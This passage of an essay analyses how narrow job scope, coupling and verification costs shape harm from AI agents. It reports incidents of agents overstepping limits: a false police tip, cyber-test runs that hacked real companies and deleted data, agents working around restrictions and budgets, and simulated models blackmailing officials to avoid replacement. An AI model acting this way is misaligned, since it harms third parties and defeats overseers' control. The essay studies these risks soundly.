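Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because organisations want to see a system work reliably on less important decisions before trusting it with critical ones. They cite a sepsis prediction tool from the medical records company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals tried it, so doctors had good reason not to hand decisions to it. If adoption generally works this way, $u$ stays low wherever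 $S$ is high, and the product of averages overstates the danger.

Some of the usage data support this. Fewer than 1% of the agent actions Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, though EY's survey found many organisations that let agents make or approve material decisions. The recorded incidents could also have been worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In none did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests and most of the others from what companies chose to publish, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

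The argument about slow adoption fits medicine well because hospitals have regulators and patients who can sue, but the agents that caused trouble in 2026 mostly worked in places with neither.

### Narrow assignments in the incidents of 2026

Most of these agents had a small assignment.

| Incident | What the agent was supposed to do | Was the role narrow? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip, July | Invent example tasks and carry them out on random web pages | No: the purpose was minor, but the range of tasks was open | One false tip about a murder, which ended up as spam |
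| Visa applications, May and August | Not public | Unclear | 20 applications on a US government form, none processed |
| UK government cyber test | Retrieve one protected item from a simulated network | Yes | Actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs |
| Four other cyber tests | Retrieve one protected item from a simulated network | Yes | Unauthorised access to real companies' systems |
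| OpenAI–Hugging Face, July | Work alone on a cyber test | Yes | About 700 agents joined an attack on a real company |
| Anthropic's internal coding log | Small requests, such as tidying up old work | Yes | Deleted work, an exposed access token, attempted changes to a live database |

The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank. The police never received the message and learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later.

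The agent needed no special permission to submit this tip, because anyone can use the form. The visa applications, which a model sent through a public page, needed none either. Most employers who talk about restricting an agent mean limiting its use of passwords and payments, which would not have stopped either submission. An agent with an open internet connection can make statements to a police force or a government, and someone there may act on them. In Philadelphia, a filter that Anthropic didn't control kept the harm small.

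The tip was one of several cases that the company disclosed together. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- reaching data behind a token or a fee;
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

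It rates the real-world impact as minimal and calls the behaviour much less severe than what it saw in its cyber tests. It attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Narrowing the task does little to prevent this, because an agent with one small goal can still work around restrictions to reach it.

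The clearest example comes from cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a standard exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its general products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in about a fifth of the runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

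Four similar incidents happened in Anthropic's own evaluations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic describes the models' actions as within "a narrow scope" because they never stopped trying to solve the assigned exercise. Their range of tasks was narrow, but each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the agents could reach the whole internet. The most serious harm in Anthropic's record came from combining a narrow range of tasks with a long unchecked run and wide access.

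The models in these cases were doing hacking exercises, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but milder versions do occur there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete the shared copies, though the user may have meant only those on one computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

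An assistant with a harmless purpose may also be dangerous if it has access to sensitive information. In simulated companies, Anthropic gave models from several developers ordinary business goals and let them read confidential information and send emails. At least some models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The scenarios left the models few other options, so they don't show how often this would happen in an office. But an assistant to a manager with a strongly bundled job would need the same access.

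Supporters of limited scope can correctly reply that all of this concerns permissions, which are easier to limit for a narrow task. An employer can list the few things an agent needs to reconcile a ledger, but nobody could list in advance what an agent needs to help with a whole job. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the protection then depends on whoever sets the permissions rather than on how the work is divided, and in the tests, specialists in AI safety set them incorrectly.

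### Many small roles at once

An agent with a small role can belong to a very large group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult test, each meant to work independently. Roughly 1,200 of them worked together instead and built a hierarchy in which a lead agent assigned jobs to the rest. Limiting each agent's computing budget did little to limit the group, because one agent passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources.

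This kind of addition requires agents to coordinate, which they still do poorly, and to have a place to do it. At most about 6 percent of OpenAI's agents took part in the incident. Agents that work for different companies usually share neither a task nor a message board, so the incident is better evidence about very large groups under one employer than about the economy as a whole.

Agents can cause serious harm without coordinating, however, if they make the same mistake. Suppose 2,000 landlords in a city screen tenants with agents built on one model, and that model misreads a certain type of payslip. Each landlord turns down a few good tenants, which is a minor error, but a nurse whose hospital prints that payslip can't rent a flat from any of them. Human landlords make different mistakes, so she would have found a home after a few attempts. The severity of an action therefore depends partly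 on how many other agents are doing the same thing, which no single employer can observe or has much reason to investigate.

### When one mistake reaches everything

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties of a system can turn small faults into disasters. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, in a fixed order and with no slack, so nobody has time to step in. Perrow thought that systems with both properties would have serious accidents however careful their staff were, which is why he called them normal.

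His main case was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a series of individually unremarkable faults led to a partial meltdown in 1979. A pump stopped, the backup pumps could not deliver water because someone had left their valves shut, and a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

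The interdependence that makes work hard to delegate to AI agents also makes their mistakes spread further once a firm has delegated it. The Mythos 5 incident is a small example. During an exercise with a single target, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most users of the programming language Python install software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database, so the exercise affected people with no connection to it.

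Most office work is much less tightly coupled than a reactor. Perrow classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, since a badly run department can go on for years without bringing down the others. An error in a report can usually wait a day to be corrected. But much of the slack in offices exists because people work slowly. If a document waits half a day in each of twelve departments, people have six working days to notice an error. If agents in those departments each take a minute, that time falls to twelve minutes. Replacing people with agents can therefore tighten an organisation's coupling even if its structure stays the same.

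Perrow's critics doubt that such accidents are inevitable. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few disasters. They credited constant training, spare capacity, and a culture in which even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Scott Sagan examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found enough near misses to lean towards Perrow's view. The carrier example gives some hope that careful organisations can use agents safely. But carriers rely on many experienced people close to the work, and firms save money by replacing such people with agents.

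### Sudden changes in scope

In both the O-ring model and the chain model, a small improvement can take a firm from using agents for little of a job to using them for most of it, with no trial period in between. If the wholesaler moved from twelve checked agents to twelve unchecked agents with wide permissions, expected harm would rise 150-fold, but managers who tracked only the error rate would see no change.

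Firms cross such thresholds at different times, which gives some protection because accidents at the first firms will warn the others. Licensed work also can't change until a regulator agrees. But in much of the economy, a few AI companies set the defaults. When Anthropic replaced approval requests with an automatic classifier on its individual and team plans, many customers' agents received wider scope at about the same time.

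A larger jump is also possible, such as the self-improving AI that Narayanan treats as an exception to his framework. The safety argument from slow adoption has the same exception, because testing a system on minor decisions first is informative only if the organisation is still using roughly the same system it tested.

### The laboratories that build AI

An average over the whole economy would be misleading if the agents that could do the most damage had the widest scope, and there is evidence that they do. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic give agents more work than almost any other employees do, and most of the incidents in the table came from laboratories' tests or internal work. Some of these tests deliberately raise several of the factors at once by telling a model to attack something, turning off the usual safeguards and letting it work for hours between human checks. Incidents in laboratories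 can also be more severe, since an agent there may work on the code, data or tests that shape the next model.

Agents take part in this work despite its interdependence, because laboratories can score much of it automatically and have more reason than anyone to accept the risk of moving fast.

The chance of harm also varies greatly between settings. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts. In the British test, the model took unsanctioned actions in one run in five. These rates are not directly comparable, because they count different behaviour and the model had no route to the internet in most of the scanned transcripts. Still, they suggest that $p$ depends far more on what an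 agent can access, and on whether it has a permitted way to complete its task, than on the model alone.

Newer models seem to take severely harmful actions less often. In a simulated copy of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

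The best reply to worries about laboratories is that there are only a few of them, and they search hard for incidents. No ordinary employer scans hundreds of millions of records of its own agents' conduct. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. But searching hard hasn't meant finding incidents quickly. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August, because an earlier search had missed the transcripts. By then the chance of reversing the harm was presumably much lower.

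Governments have begun to demand that AI companies respond to such incidents quickly. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes officials who told the companies that disclosing and correcting these incidents is "not optional". The officials' statement included no penalty for companies that don't comply.

### Keeping the role and losing the influence

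Some harms don't come from any action that a person could have checked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any hostile AI. The economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because people vote, buy and complain, and partly because these systems have needed human workers, taxpayers, audiences and soldiers. If AI replaces people in those roles, people may keep their formal means of control but lose the influence that came from being needed. A government that lives on taxes from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like some states with large oil revenues.

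Suppose a city uses one agent to forecast its revenue, one to rank road repairs, one to draft planning decisions and one to summarise residents' complaints. Each has a narrow role, and officials approve everything. But councillors rely on the agents to know how much money there is, what the options are and what residents want. If the summaries give little weight to complaints made by phone, councillors gradually hear less about older residents' concerns, and the council passes many proper votes based on a false picture of the city. The five-factor formula would give an expected harm close to zero, since no single action is harmful.

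Limited scope offers some protection against dangerous autonomous action if people have a real part in decisions. A head of engineering who knows things no agent knows can refuse because her company needs her, but she has much less bargaining power if it needs only her signature. The number of people who still hold decision-making jobs is therefore a poor measure of this risk. Measuring it would require counting how often their decisions differ from what the agents proposed, and recording why.

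*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related process in which many small disruptions weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Its example begins with AI displacing human labour until people can't afford what they need. Strong bundles would slow that process by keeping people in work. They do less to prevent the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can continue even if everybody is employed.

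*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Task interdependence is one of the more plausible causes of an interruption. If agents remain unable for decades to do work that requires trust and local knowledge, the economy will still need people to do it. The AT&T case suggests that such a delay can last a generation, but that firms eventually find a way round it.

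### Too few people to check

How long people keep a real role depends partly on whether enough of them can judge the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the spread of capable AI as a race between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The first falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the second falls slowly because verification takes the time of someone who knows the subject. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and verification becomes the scarce resource.

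Suppose a bank employs 100 experts who can each properly check 9,600 of its agents' credit decisions a year, or 960,000 in all. If the agents make a million decisions this year, the experts can check 96 percent of them. If the number of decisions doubles every year, the same experts can check only 3 percent after five years. Almost all of the agents' decisions would then go unchecked, although no manager had decided to give the agents more scope.

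Catalini and colleagues share Garicano's worry that firms without juniors will run short of experts, a problem they call the missing junior loop. They add that experts help make themselves unnecessary when they write down what they know for AI to use. A firm saves money today by relying on other firms to train its future checkers, but if every firm does this, there will be nobody to hire.

Like the argument for limited scope, their theory starts from the fact that checking interdependent work is expensive, but it predicts nearly the opposite. If checking costs more than delegation saves, a firm can keep the work with people, as the argument for limited scope assumes, or delegate it without checking. Catalini and colleagues think delegating without checking is often rational for the firm, because the firm collects the savings while other people bear part of the risk.

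The two predictions therefore depend on who bears the losses from an agent's mistakes. A firm has much less reason to check an agent's work when the losses fall on strangers or come years later, as with the insurer that drops its reviewers. Some lawyers filed AI drafts without checking them even though their own licences were at stake.

Catalini and colleagues expect a market in which companies sell an agent's work along with a guarantee of it. An insurer that had to pay for agents' mistakes would want to charge more for unchecked actions and wide permissions, which would give firms a reason to limit both. To set the price, though, the insurer would have to know how carefully its customers' staff review what they approve, and neither an insurer nor a judge can learn that from a signature on the file.
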